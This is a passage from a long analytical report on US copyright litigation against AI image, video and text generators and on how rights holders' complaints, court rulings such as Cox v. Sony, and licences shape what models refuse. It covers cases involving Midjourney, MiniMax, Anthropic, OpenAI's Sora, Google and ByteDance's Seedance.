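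Filters for nudity also make mistakes. Midjourney warns users in an error message that its moderation "might have gotten confused". But the company can set stricter rules than the law requires, so it doesn't need to show that a nude is illegal before refusing it. It can also refuse every picture of Darth Vader, including parodies. Disney may not be able to force it to do so, because copyright gives Disney no right to stop fair uses.

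A filter that blocked some of the names in the complaint could go too far. Disney owns its films of *Aladdin* and *The Little Mermaid*, but both draw on much older stories that anyone can illustrate. Blocking the word "Aladdin" would also stop a picture based on the original tale. A filter that checked finished images might distinguish Disney's design from another artist's, and the studios ask for checks on both prompts and images.

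The studios want a court order forbidding Midjourney to offer its service "without appropriate copyright protection measures", but the order would not define "appropriate". Georgetown Law expects such an order to shut the whole service down at least temporarily. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, says that they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and characters, and that any copyright holder would ask the same of any infringer.

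US law allows courts to issue reasonable orders to prevent infringement, so the studios wouldn't have to sue again over each new picture. If they proved that Midjourney had repeatedly copied Darth Vader, a judge could order it to take steps to prevent further copying. An order blocking every depiction of him, or characters not mentioned in the case, would be much harder to justify. Existing copyright law therefore supports demands for some filtering more clearly than demands for complete refusal.

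### The Midjourney case in December 2026

No court has yet decided whether Midjourney's pictures infringe or whether fair use excuses them. Warner Bros. brought a similar suit in September 2025, and the court later combined the two cases.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject one of the studios' claims, that it knowingly contributed to infringement by its users, citing the Supreme Court's March decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which narrowed secondary liability. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that nothing showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios had described a public gallery on Midjourney's website where a search for "Darth Vader" brought up pictures of him. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports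 their reply that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

Midjourney has some reason for optimism about its motion, which was still pending in mid-October. In August, the judge in the OpenAI litigation refused to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new claims that Microsoft had contributed to infringement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Midjourney's motion doesn't cover the claim that the company directly infringes by making the pictures, so that claim will survive even if the motion succeeds.

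Midjourney also wants the studios to disclose how they use AI internally. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) explains that the company hopes to show that the studios train models on other people's work too, which it says would be evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. A ruling in June limited what Midjourney could obtain, and the company asked the court to reconsider.

On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos used to train five generations of its image model and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) notes that a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The suit focuses on outputs, but the files could help the studios show which films the model learned its characters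 from.

Their output theory has already survived an early challenge in a case against another company. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese developer MiniMax over Hailuo, a generator it advertised as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the claims, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026). A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling only lets the claims proceed.

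If the studios win on outputs, they may still wait a long time for large damages. Generated pictures differ from the originals and from one another, so the studios may have to argue about similarity and fair use one picture at a time.

### How filters help a developer defend its training

Guardrails may also affect whether a developer could lawfully train on copyrighted work. In May 2025, in the report that reproduced ChatGPT's hidden instructions, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that training a general model on a large and varied collection of works "will often be transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, which favours fair use. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Pre-Publication Version of Report Regarding Generative AI Training* adds the qualification that how far the use is fair depends on which works the developer used, where it got them, why it used them and what controls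 it placed on outputs. Blocking copies of its training material therefore strengthens a developer's defence.

Courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office's report. The Office released it as a pre-publication version and said it expected no substantive changes to the analysis. The Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress the day before the release and reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).

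The following month, two federal judges gave weight to what the models produced when they ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic used software to keep infringing text from reaching users. The plaintiffs didn't claim that any such text had reached users, and he wrote that they would have had a different case if it had. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books got no more than about 50 words from Meta's models.

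The rulings give developers a reason to install a filter, although neither judge said the law requires one. A filter that blocks long quotations can help defend the legality of training the whole model, and a company might accept many wrongful refusals in exchange for that protection. This incentive could matter more than the damages for any single picture, and it exists even if no rights holder ever complains about an output.

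The same reasoning can hurt rights holders, because developers who filter well find it easier to argue that training without permission was fair. An author who objects mainly to the training may gain little from refusals that strengthen the developer's case. The Copyright Alliance disputes the reasoning, arguing that developers are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and that training does not serve a transformative purpose.

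### Performers and small creators

Actors and singers rely less on copyright than studios do. A studio usually owns the film, while an actor's rights in her face and voice come mainly from state law. SAG-AFTRA, the union for US film and television performers, made digital replicas a central issue in its 2023 strike and won contract terms requiring studios to get consent and pay when they use them. It wants AI services to get consent first too. In October 2025 its president, Sean Astin, backed an opt-in rule for Sora in a joint statement with OpenAI and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared in the app without his permission.

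Performers object partly on grounds of dignity. A viral Seedance video showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fight that neither had performed. A studio licence wouldn't settle an actor's objection to such a video, because the studio can license its character but not necessarily the actor's face. Satire complicates the objection, since comedians have long imitated famous people without asking them.

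Many small creators also want stronger refusals, and some have gone to court. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in 2023. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that McKernan and Ortiz had to concede their infringement claims at first because they had not registered any copyrights, and that the judge limited Andersen's claims to her registered works. Refusals could protect artists in McKernan's position without registration fees or a lawyer, so they may be more useful to those artists than to a studio that can afford to sue.

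However, illustrators often fear that a model will imitate their style, which copyright doesn't protect. The Copyright Office acknowledged that pictures or texts in a similar style can damage the market for an artist's work, as National Law Review notes. The artists' original complaint also included a claim under the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name or likeness. That right could offer some protection when people put an artist's name in a prompt, but a service that refuses to imitate a style goes beyond enforcing copyright.

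Writers have asked for more than existing law gives them. In a 2023 open letter to AI companies, the Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, called for payment when AI output draws on their books, whether or not that output infringes copyright.

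## The view that generative models will not follow the platforms' path

Some lawyers and AI companies think YouTube's history is a poor guide to what models will refuse. When YouTube built its filter, a company that ignored a complaint risked becoming liable for its users' infringement. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court sharply reduced that risk in a case about an internet provider. AI companies also refuse many things that no rights holder has complained about. They can buy licences instead of blocking, and some publish models that people run on their own computers. If this view is right, a studio's complaint should influence an AI company much less than it once influenced YouTube.

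### The ruling in Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million US subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detected illegal song-sharing and traced it to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox could match a connection to a customer's account, but it couldn't tell which person in a household, coffee shop or dormitory had shared the song.

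Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account. If more notices came, it suspended service until the subscriber responded, and after 13 it could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. The music companies sued over 10,017 works, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

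The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. All nine justices sided with Cox, and seven joined the majority opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. Under that opinion, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A rights holder can prove this intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement, for instance in its advertising, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A company isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and does little to stop them.

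Lower courts had long applied a looser test, under which a company was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Beach, Getzelman and Webb (2026), in *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, trace this test to a 1971 appeals court ruling. A notice established knowledge, so the rights holder had only to show material contribution. After *Cox*, a company can read the notice, carry on as before and still escape liability on that ground. In the earlier illustration, a notice used to raise *p*, the chance of a successful claim, but now it may hardly change *p* if the claim rests on what users did.

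Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. She wrote that it "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", since an internet provider has little reason to earn protection from a liability it no longer faces. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing in future under such a rule. The majority replied that Section 512 only creates defences and was never meant to make anyone liable. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) welcomed the decision as a corrective.

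### What rights holders did next

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) applies the reasoning directly to AI. A chatbot or image generator has many lawful uses, so a company that doesn't steer customers towards infringement should not be liable just because some of them infringe.

Several rights holders have since given up claims of this kind. On 20 April, 26 days after the decision, the music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics permanently dropped their claims that it was liable for its users' infringement. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason, but the timing suggests that the decision prompted it. *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* agreed to the permanent dismissal of their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to its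 users' infringement, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in August. The same site's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts that most of the remaining claims will also be dismissed.

Notices still have some force. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer continue his suit against Twitter, which he said had ignored more than 100 takedown notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished Twitter from Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This early ruling suggests that a company should respond to complaints in some way, but not that it must grant them.

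Another early ruling could matter more to AI companies. Authors sued the chip maker NVIDIA over a software toolkit for building language models. The toolkit had many lawful uses, but the authors challenged particular scripts in it, which they said existed only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May the judge let that claim proceed. A studio might similarly challenge an image generator's ready-made "space saga" style or character template instead of the whole service.

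Advertising is riskier still. MiniMax used the studios' characters to promote Hailuo and paid Instagram users to demonstrate it. It also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman (2026). *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that MiniMax's co-defendant Nanonoble cited *Cox* in April. The judge still let the claim proceed in May, because the studios had plausibly alleged that the advertising encouraged infringement.

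A company in MiniMax's position could remove Spider-Man from its advertisements and let its model keep drawing him for anyone who asks. Adding a filter would still help its legal defence. In its 2005 decision against the file-sharing service Grokster, the Supreme Court treated the lack of filters as one sign that the defendants wanted people to infringe. *Cox* repeats that a failure to prevent infringement can't prove intent on its own, but it also counts Cox's warnings and suspensions in the company's favour. A developer's refusals could also count in its favour.

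*Cox* is also a decision about US law, so it gives a developer no help in a German court and doesn't affect the complaint channel in the EU's code of practice.

### When the service makes the copy

*Cox* concerns liability for copying by other people. Cox's network carried files that its subscribers had chosen, whereas the studios accuse Midjourney of distributing copies itself (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Since direct infringement doesn't depend on knowledge, the studios can win on that claim without having sent a notice.

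The MiniMax judge found a similar theory plausible. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) says that he relied on samples the studios' lawyers had generated, which suggested that Hailuo readily produced infringing images on request. The studios also alleged that the pictures often contained costumes, accessories and background details the prompts had not mentioned, much like Midjourney's picture of Yoda.

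The lyrics case against Anthropic may produce an earlier answer for text. In Concord Music Group's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude has "reproduced, displayed, and distributed" their lyrics on demand. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replies that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. The publishers have given up their claims over infringement by users, so they would have no infringement claim left over Claude's answers if the judge decided that users make the copies.

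Both sides' motions appeared to still be pending after a hearing in late October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that Judge Eumi Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

### Midjourney's claim to a notice system

Midjourney wants courts to treat it much like a host, and says the studios could have sent it takedown notices under Section 512. This makes some sense, because Disney knows which characters it owns and which companies it has licensed, and Midjourney often doesn't. YouTube gives a similar reason for leaving Content ID disputes to the claimant.

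The safe harbour for hosts covers material stored "at the direction of a user", and the lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed disagreed on whether that includes a picture made from a customer's prompt. Kelsey Farish, a London entertainment lawyer, called it a "weak argument" to give consumers the means to infringe and then leave compliance to them, although she added that not every copy is unlawful. Midjourney's position looks stronger for pictures that remain in its public gallery, where a copyright owner can at least point to a particular page.

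Even if Midjourney won this argument, notices would work badly for generated pictures. Midjourney could delete the picture of Darth Vader identified in a notice, but another customer could produce a new one seconds later, perhaps in a private account that Disney's lawyers can't see. To give the notice any lasting effect, Midjourney would have to stop its model from drawing Darth Vader at all. Complainants could then use takedown notices to order refusals, as critics of the platform model fear.

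Losing the argument could lead to even more refusals. Suppose customers ask for 1,000 characters from 1,000 different registered works, and none of the owners has complained. A host in the safe harbour could wait for the owners' notices, but a company whose generator infringes directly would be liable without them. If every owner sued and won the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, the company would owe $750,000.

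Most owners would never sue, so the real exposure is smaller. But the company can't know in advance which owners will, and a cautious company would block famous characters before receiving any complaint. The comparison with platforms does fail here, but this difference would lead to more refusals, rather than the fewer that some people expect.

### Guardrails as evidence against the developer

A ruling in the lyrics case shows how a filter can become a legal problem. In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' claims over infringement by Claude's users, and the publishers tried again with more detail. They pointed out that Anthropic's guardrails analysed prompts and answers to catch copyrighted lyrics, so the company could see when users asked for them. In October 2025 she accepted this as a plausible basis for the claim. She wrote that, if the allegations were true, Anthropic had "actual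 knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

The judge also accepted for now that Anthropic might profit from the infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* summarises the publishers' allegation that Anthropic earns money when a user asks for lyrics and again when its developer interface returns them.

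A company deciding whether to build a lyrics detector would have drawn an awkward lesson from this ruling. *Cox* changed the position five months later:

| What the company does | Claim that it knowingly contributed, before *Cox* | The same claim after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look for lyrics | Weak, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | Weak |
| Detects lyrics but lets some through | Much stronger | Weak, unless it also encouraged infringement |
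| Detects lyrics and refuses them all | Little left to sue over | Little left to sue over |

Before *Cox*, companies in the middle row were in the worst position. A company could leave that row by checking less, which would mean fewer refusals, or by refusing everything its detector flagged, which would mean more. Companies that already had a detector would probably have chosen to refuse. Suppose a music critic asks Claude to comment on two lines of a song and the detector flags them. If the company lets the lines through, the log might become evidence against it. If it refuses, it annoys the critic but faces no other consequence.

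*Cox* removes much of that pressure, because the log now proves only knowledge. A developer can check for lyrics, refuse to print whole songs and allow the critic's two lines, and the matches it permits don't strengthen a claim that it contributed to infringement. It can also present its refusals as proof that it discouraged copying. Developers therefore take less legal risk when they build guardrails and when they leave exceptions for lawful uses.

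How much this helps depends on who makes the copy. If the developer is the direct infringer, a record showing that it saw the copying and let it continue could support a finding of wilful infringement, which would raise the maximum statutory damages fivefold. Vicarious liability, a separate form of secondary liability, applies to companies that can control an infringement and profit directly from it, whether or not they know about it. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case against Cox. Beach and colleagues expect rights holders to argue that AI services can see their users' prompts more easily than an internet provider can see its customers' activity. A working detector would be good evidence that a service can control infringement.

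A guardrail that catches nearly everything avoids most of these problems. The same publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026, seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic, which had agreed a year earlier to keep its lyric guardrails, replied that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026). On 4 November the judge dismissed claims against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but let the publishers amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported. Whatever the judge's reasons, a rights holder without examples is in a weak position, and thorough refusals make examples scarce, which remains a reason to refuse even after *Cox*.

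### Refusals that nobody asked for

Much of what models refuse has nothing to do with copyright. Midjourney blocks nudity and gore because it doesn't want to be known for them, or because its customers and business partners object. Developers have similar reasons to refuse help with violence or fraud. People who doubt the platform comparison can fairly say that AI companies would have built filters even if no studio had complained. YouTube, by contrast, built Content ID for rights holders from the beginning.

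This explains why the filters exist better than it explains why they contain particular names. A picture of SpongeBob repairing a bicycle wouldn't damage anyone's reputation or put off advertisers. A company would refuse to produce it mainly because somebody owns SpongeBob. The developer probably has a commercial interest in allowing such pictures. The lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Government that Midjourney obviously doesn't want copyright controls because its users like recognisable characters. Outside pressure, or the fear of it, is therefore most likely to matter when models refuse to produce characters.

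The existing filters also make that pressure more effective. YouTube had to build a new matching system to satisfy the record labels, but an AI company that already checks every prompt for nudity can add a rule about cartoon characters to the same check. Filters that a developer built for its own reasons may therefore make it easier to give in to other people's demands.

### Licences in place of blocks

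AI companies can also pay for permission. The music publishers say copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed songs for training to the music companies Udio and Klay Vision. Among the big record labels, Universal and Warner have signed licences with Udio, and Warner has settled with Udio's rival Suno. In August 2026 Sony was still suing both Udio and Suno, and Universal was still suing Suno. Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI, but the plan collapsed. If deals like these become normal, models may produce much of what they now refuse.

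Rights holders on YouTube mostly chose money over blocking, which supports this prediction but doesn't show that complaints lose their influence. Universal and Warner settled with Udio and licensed their music to it only after suing it. A rights holder that can make a service refuse its songs can also charge for lifting the refusal.

A developer with a reliable filter also has bargaining power, because it can keep refusing requests for the material instead of accepting the price. It has less power the more its customers want the material. A general chatbot can probably do without song lyrics, but a service for making fan videos would struggle without famous characters. Refusals on a service like that are more likely to end when the two sides agree on a fee.

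Licences also strengthen the case against companies that haven't bought one. The publishers cite their deals with Udio and Klay Vision as proof that a market for AI training licences exists, and say that Anthropic's unlicensed use damages it. They rely on an appeals court decision that treated licences for a handful of works as enough to show a real market. Anthropic denies that the publishers can claim such a market. If the courts side with the publishers, each new deal will make it riskier for the next developer to train without a licence, and refusing to produce the owner's material won't remove that risk if the complaint is about training.

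In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) warns that a licensing system would leave AI development to the few companies that can afford the deals, and that the relatively few copyright owners able to offer them could veto it. The brief is about training, and its warning is a prediction, but the same reasoning applies to outputs. A large service might pay for the right to draw SpongeBob while a small competitor has to refuse, so a user's freedom to make a lawful parody would depend on which service she could afford.

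### Models that people run themselves

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run the model without the developer's filters, as Hoag and colleagues did with the three models that refused nothing. Once a model is on a hundred thousand home computers, its developer cannot delete it for everyone at once, the way YouTube can delete a video.

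These developers are also in a better legal position. When someone generates a picture of Darth Vader on a home computer, the developer's machines are not involved, so it is hard to say that the developer copied the character at that moment. The developer is more like Sony in the 1984 case over its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court cleared Sony because people could also use the recorder lawfully, and *Cox* relies heavily on that decision. A general image model also has many lawful uses. If *Cox* protects any AI developers from claims over what users make, it should protect these developers.

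A developer that publishes its model's weights can still face copyright claims. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed artists to add a claim that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had induced infringement, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved*. *Cox* has since narrowed such claims, so the artists would now have to show that Stability actively encouraged infringement, not just that it knew what its model could do. Claims over the training itself don't depend on *Cox*.

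Rights holders can also pressure a developer before it releases a model's weights. A model trained without Disney's films will draw Disney's characters badly wherever it runs. Trained refusals also remain in the released weights, although skilled users can retrain the model to remove them. A developer that expects to lose control of its model on release may therefore remove more from the training data than one that can add a filter later.

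Most people will not set up an image model at home when they can open an app. A company that offers a published model through an app can filter the pictures, as Midjourney can, because its own computers make them. Downloadable models mainly help determined users, including some who want to make parodies or sell pirated T-shirts. They may also lead hosted services to refuse a little less, because more skilled customers have a reason to leave a service that refuses too much.

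## Whether complaints from rights holders change what models refuse

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, have tightened their models' refusals, or promised to, after public complaints from rights holders. Midjourney has faced similar complaints since at least 2024, but in tests published in October 2026 it generated studio characters more often than any competitor. So complaints don't make every company tighten its refusals, and when a company did so after a complaint, something else may have caused the change.

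### How to tell a response from a coincidence

AI companies constantly adjust their filters, so some changes will follow a complaint by chance. Timing is better evidence that a complaint caused a change when the change comes within days and reverses a policy the company has only just introduced. It is weaker evidence when months pass and a new model comes out in between, because new models often come with new filters anyway.

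The change should also match the scope of the complaint. If Disney writes to a developer and the model stops drawing Elsa but still draws Batman, who belongs to Warner Bros., Disney's letter is the most likely reason. If both characters disappear on the same day, the developer may have decided to block famous characters in general, perhaps to avoid further complaints.

A refusal that persists in later models is more convincing evidence that a complaint changed what models refuse than one that disappears after press coverage fades. The hardest thing to establish is what the developer would have done without the complaint. The closest substitute is a comparison with a company that received a similar complaint and did nothing, or one that added the same refusals without any known complaint.

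The public record is also skewed toward complaints that the sender publicised or took to court. Outsiders rarely hear about a letter that a company quietly obeys or an illustrator's email that nobody answers. The known cases can therefore show that complaints sometimes work, but not how often.

| Service | Complaint | Main demand | What changed | Time taken | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
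| Claude | Music publishers' lawsuit, October 2023 | Stop printing lyrics and training on them | A binding promise to keep lyric guardrails; training continued | 14 months | Anthropic already had some guardrails |
| Sora 2 | Objections from Hollywood around the launch, September 2025 | Ask permission before using characters | OpenAI announced a move towards opt-in | 3 days | Plans to sell licences; complaints about real people's likenesses |
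| Gemini | Disney's letter, December 2025 | Stop producing Disney characters | Refusals of prompts naming them | About two months at most | Google's other business with Disney |
| Seedance | Letters from Disney and other studios, February 2026 | Stop producing studio characters; remove them from training data | A pledge, a delayed launch and stronger filters | Days for the pledge, over five months for the new model | Pressure from senators; plans to expand abroad |
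| Midjourney | Letters by December 2024, lawsuits in 2025 | Filter prompts and pictures | No clear reduction by October 2026 | At least 22 months so far | |

### The lyrics agreement

The dispute over Claude and song lyrics links a complaint to a refusal more directly than the others, because a judge approved the terms in writing. After the music publishers sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023, they asked for an order that would have stopped Claude from reproducing their lyrics, and Anthropic from training new models on them, while the case was running.

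The two sides agreed on the first half, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement on 2 January 2025. Anthropic had to keep its existing guardrails and apply equivalent ones to every new model and product. It could redesign them as long as they didn't become materially less effective. An agreement covering only the models of early 2025 would soon have had little effect, because companies replace their models so often.

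If a new version of Claude prints the chorus of a song owned by Concord, one of the publishers, Concord can send Anthropic a written notice that the guardrails have failed. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, with Concord's cooperation, and then reply in detail, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating that it won't. If they still disagree, they can go back to the judge.

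The procedure resembles notice and takedown, except that a takedown removes one file, while a successful notice to Anthropic changes Claude's answer to everyone who asks for that song. The publishers can also complain about partial lyrics and new text derived from lyrics. A critic who wants Claude's help with two lines of a song has no part in the procedure. Copyright law might well allow her to use those lines, but only Anthropic can make that argument.

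The publishers' lawsuit may not have created Anthropic's guardrails. Anthropic had some before the suit, strengthened them afterwards, and described the agreement as consistent with its existing priorities. The publishers mainly gained assurance that Anthropic could not quietly drop the guardrails while the case continued, even if customers wanted lyrics or a ruling such as *Cox* lowered the legal risk.

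The refusals seem to have lasted, judging by the lack of examples in the publishers' second lawsuit.

In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the publishers' request to bar Anthropic from using their lyrics to train models while the case ran. The publishers had not specified which songs the order would cover, and their changing catalogues could have extended it to hundreds of thousands. They also hadn't shown harm that money couldn't repair later, since much of what they described was lost licensing income. The judge was reluctant, too, to define a market for training licences before any court had settled whether such training was fair use. That question still appeared to be open in this case more than three years after the publishers first sued.

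### Sora 2 and the three-day reversal

OpenAI changed its policy much faster with Sora 2, though some famous complaints had less influence than the order of events suggests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had begun telling studios and talent agencies about its opt-out rule in the days before the launch on 30 September 2025. On 3 October Sam Altman wrote on his blog that rights holders would get "more granular control over generation of characters". He compared the new rule to the existing one that required real people's consent to use their faces, and said that owners could exclude their characters altogether.

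The Motion Picture Association (MPA) publicly demanded action on 6 October, three days after Altman's post. It acknowledged that OpenAI had promised owners more control "soon" but insisted that preventing infringement was still OpenAI's job. CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. Neither complaint could have caused Altman's announcement, but both may have affected how strictly OpenAI carried it out.

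Altman said OpenAI had been taking feedback from rights holders, among others, so private objections probably mattered more. Within about a week of the launch, users were complaining that Sora rejected their prompts for "similarity to third-party content", and some of the blocked characters were in the public domain. That wording fits complaints from copyright owners better than a general concern about safety. We can't tell from it whose complaints counted, because OpenAI changed the rule for all characters at once.

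CODA wanted more than opt-in. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission before a work is used and has no system that lets companies avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards. It asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission and to deal sincerely with their complaints about Sora's videos. A rule about which characters may appear in new videos doesn't meet the demand about training.

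OpenAI may have planned to tighten the rules anyway. A company can launch with few restrictions, let famous characters attract attention, and add filters once the product is well known. Sora reached the top of Apple's US download chart on the day of Altman's post. In that post, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, many for tiny audiences. He added that OpenAI would have to earn money from them and wanted to share some of it with rights holders. Rights holders are more likely to sign up for revenue sharing if the service has stopped offering their characters for free.

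Even if that was the plan, the complaints could have determined when OpenAI carried it out. A company testing how much rights holders will tolerate has to hear their objections to learn the limit. OpenAI changed the policy when it was only three days old, which is still good evidence that the objections had some effect.

The refusals soon became the basis for a licence. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes the deal of 11 December 2025, in which Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and agreed to license characters to it for three years. The companies did not publish the full terms. More than 200 characters were due to appear in Sora, without the actors' faces or voices. Ten weeks before the deal, OpenAI had been using Disney's characters without permission, until Disney objected.

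OpenAI then announced in March 2026 that it would close the app and the developer interface. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 per active user. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products. Sunil (2026) notes in *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* that the Disney partnership also ended.

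Those reports attribute the closure to cost and falling use, not copyright. The new refusals may have driven some users away, since many had come to make videos of famous characters, but people often lose interest in a new app for other reasons. Because Sora closed, nobody can find out whether its refusals would have lasted through several new versions.

### Disney's letter to Google

On 10 December 2025, the day before it announced the OpenAI deal, Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale. Disney said Google's image and video models copied characters from films such as *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Star Wars*, and that months of talks had achieved nothing. It wanted Google to stop and to add technical measures to prevent further copying.

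Google conceded little at first. It mentioned its long relationship with Disney, said that it trained on public data from the open web, and pointed to the controls it already offered copyright owners, including Content ID. But in early 2026, Deadline reported that Google's Gemini chatbot and Nano Banana image generator had begun refusing prompts for Disney characters they had drawn in December. The refusal message gave the reason as "concerns from third-party content providers".

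This error message is more informative than most. It shows that someone outside the company objected, though not who, and it is hard to explain as a routine safety measure. The best check would have been to request an image of Batman, whom Disney doesn't own, on the same day. If Gemini had drawn him but refused to draw Elsa, the block would almost certainly have been a response to Disney.

Disney also had a commercial reason to write that week. Its chief executive at the time, Bob Iger, said OpenAI's licence would be exclusive for the first year. An exclusive right to generate images of Elsa is worth much less if a competitor's chatbot generates them for free, so Google's refusals would have protected the value of the new licence as well as Disney's copyright.

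### Seedance 2.0

The best-documented case of a company changing a model under pressure from Hollywood is ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, released on 12 February 2026. Four days later the model was still available only in China, according to Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026). Clips spread abroad immediately. The day after the release, Disney sent ByteDance a letter accusing it of supplying the model "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters". The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* warned that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company might be nearly impossible.

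ByteDance gave way within days, at least in public, saying over the weekend that it had heard the concerns and would strengthen its safeguards. In *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook*, marsmag expressed surprise that the company had "actually caved".

In a letter of 20 February, the MPA's general counsel, Karyn Temple, accused ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement" and told it to stop immediately. Axios reports in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) that the letter gave examples of material copied from the MPA's members, including SpongeBob and a scene from *Stranger Things*. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk says in *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) that the MPA rejected general statements and asked for measures it could verify. Sony Pictures joined other studios in asking ByteDance to remove their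 work from the training data and build controls into the service.

ByteDance then postponed the model's launch outside China while its lawyers dealt with the complaints and its engineers added safeguards. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* cites a report in The Information that the company had planned the worldwide release for mid-March. Paying users in China were already having trouble with harmless prompts.

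The delay is stronger evidence than the pledge to improve safeguards, because postponing a launch puts off revenue and gives competitors time. But the delay was short. By the end of March ByteDance was moving ahead with the international release, and it added the model to its video-editing app, CapCut. According to The Next Web (2026), ByteDance marked videos with visible or hidden signs of their origin and filtered prompts, but inventive wording could still produce characters that closely resembled protected ones.

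By then ByteDance faced other pressures. On 17 March US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called its pledges "a delay tactic" and demanded that it shut the model down, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), a press release from Blackburn's office. Their letter came a month after the pledge and so can't have prompted it, but it could have influenced the later safeguards. The Next Web suggests that the watermarks anticipated European rules on labelling AI output, due that August, but those rules wouldn't explain a block on SpongeBob.

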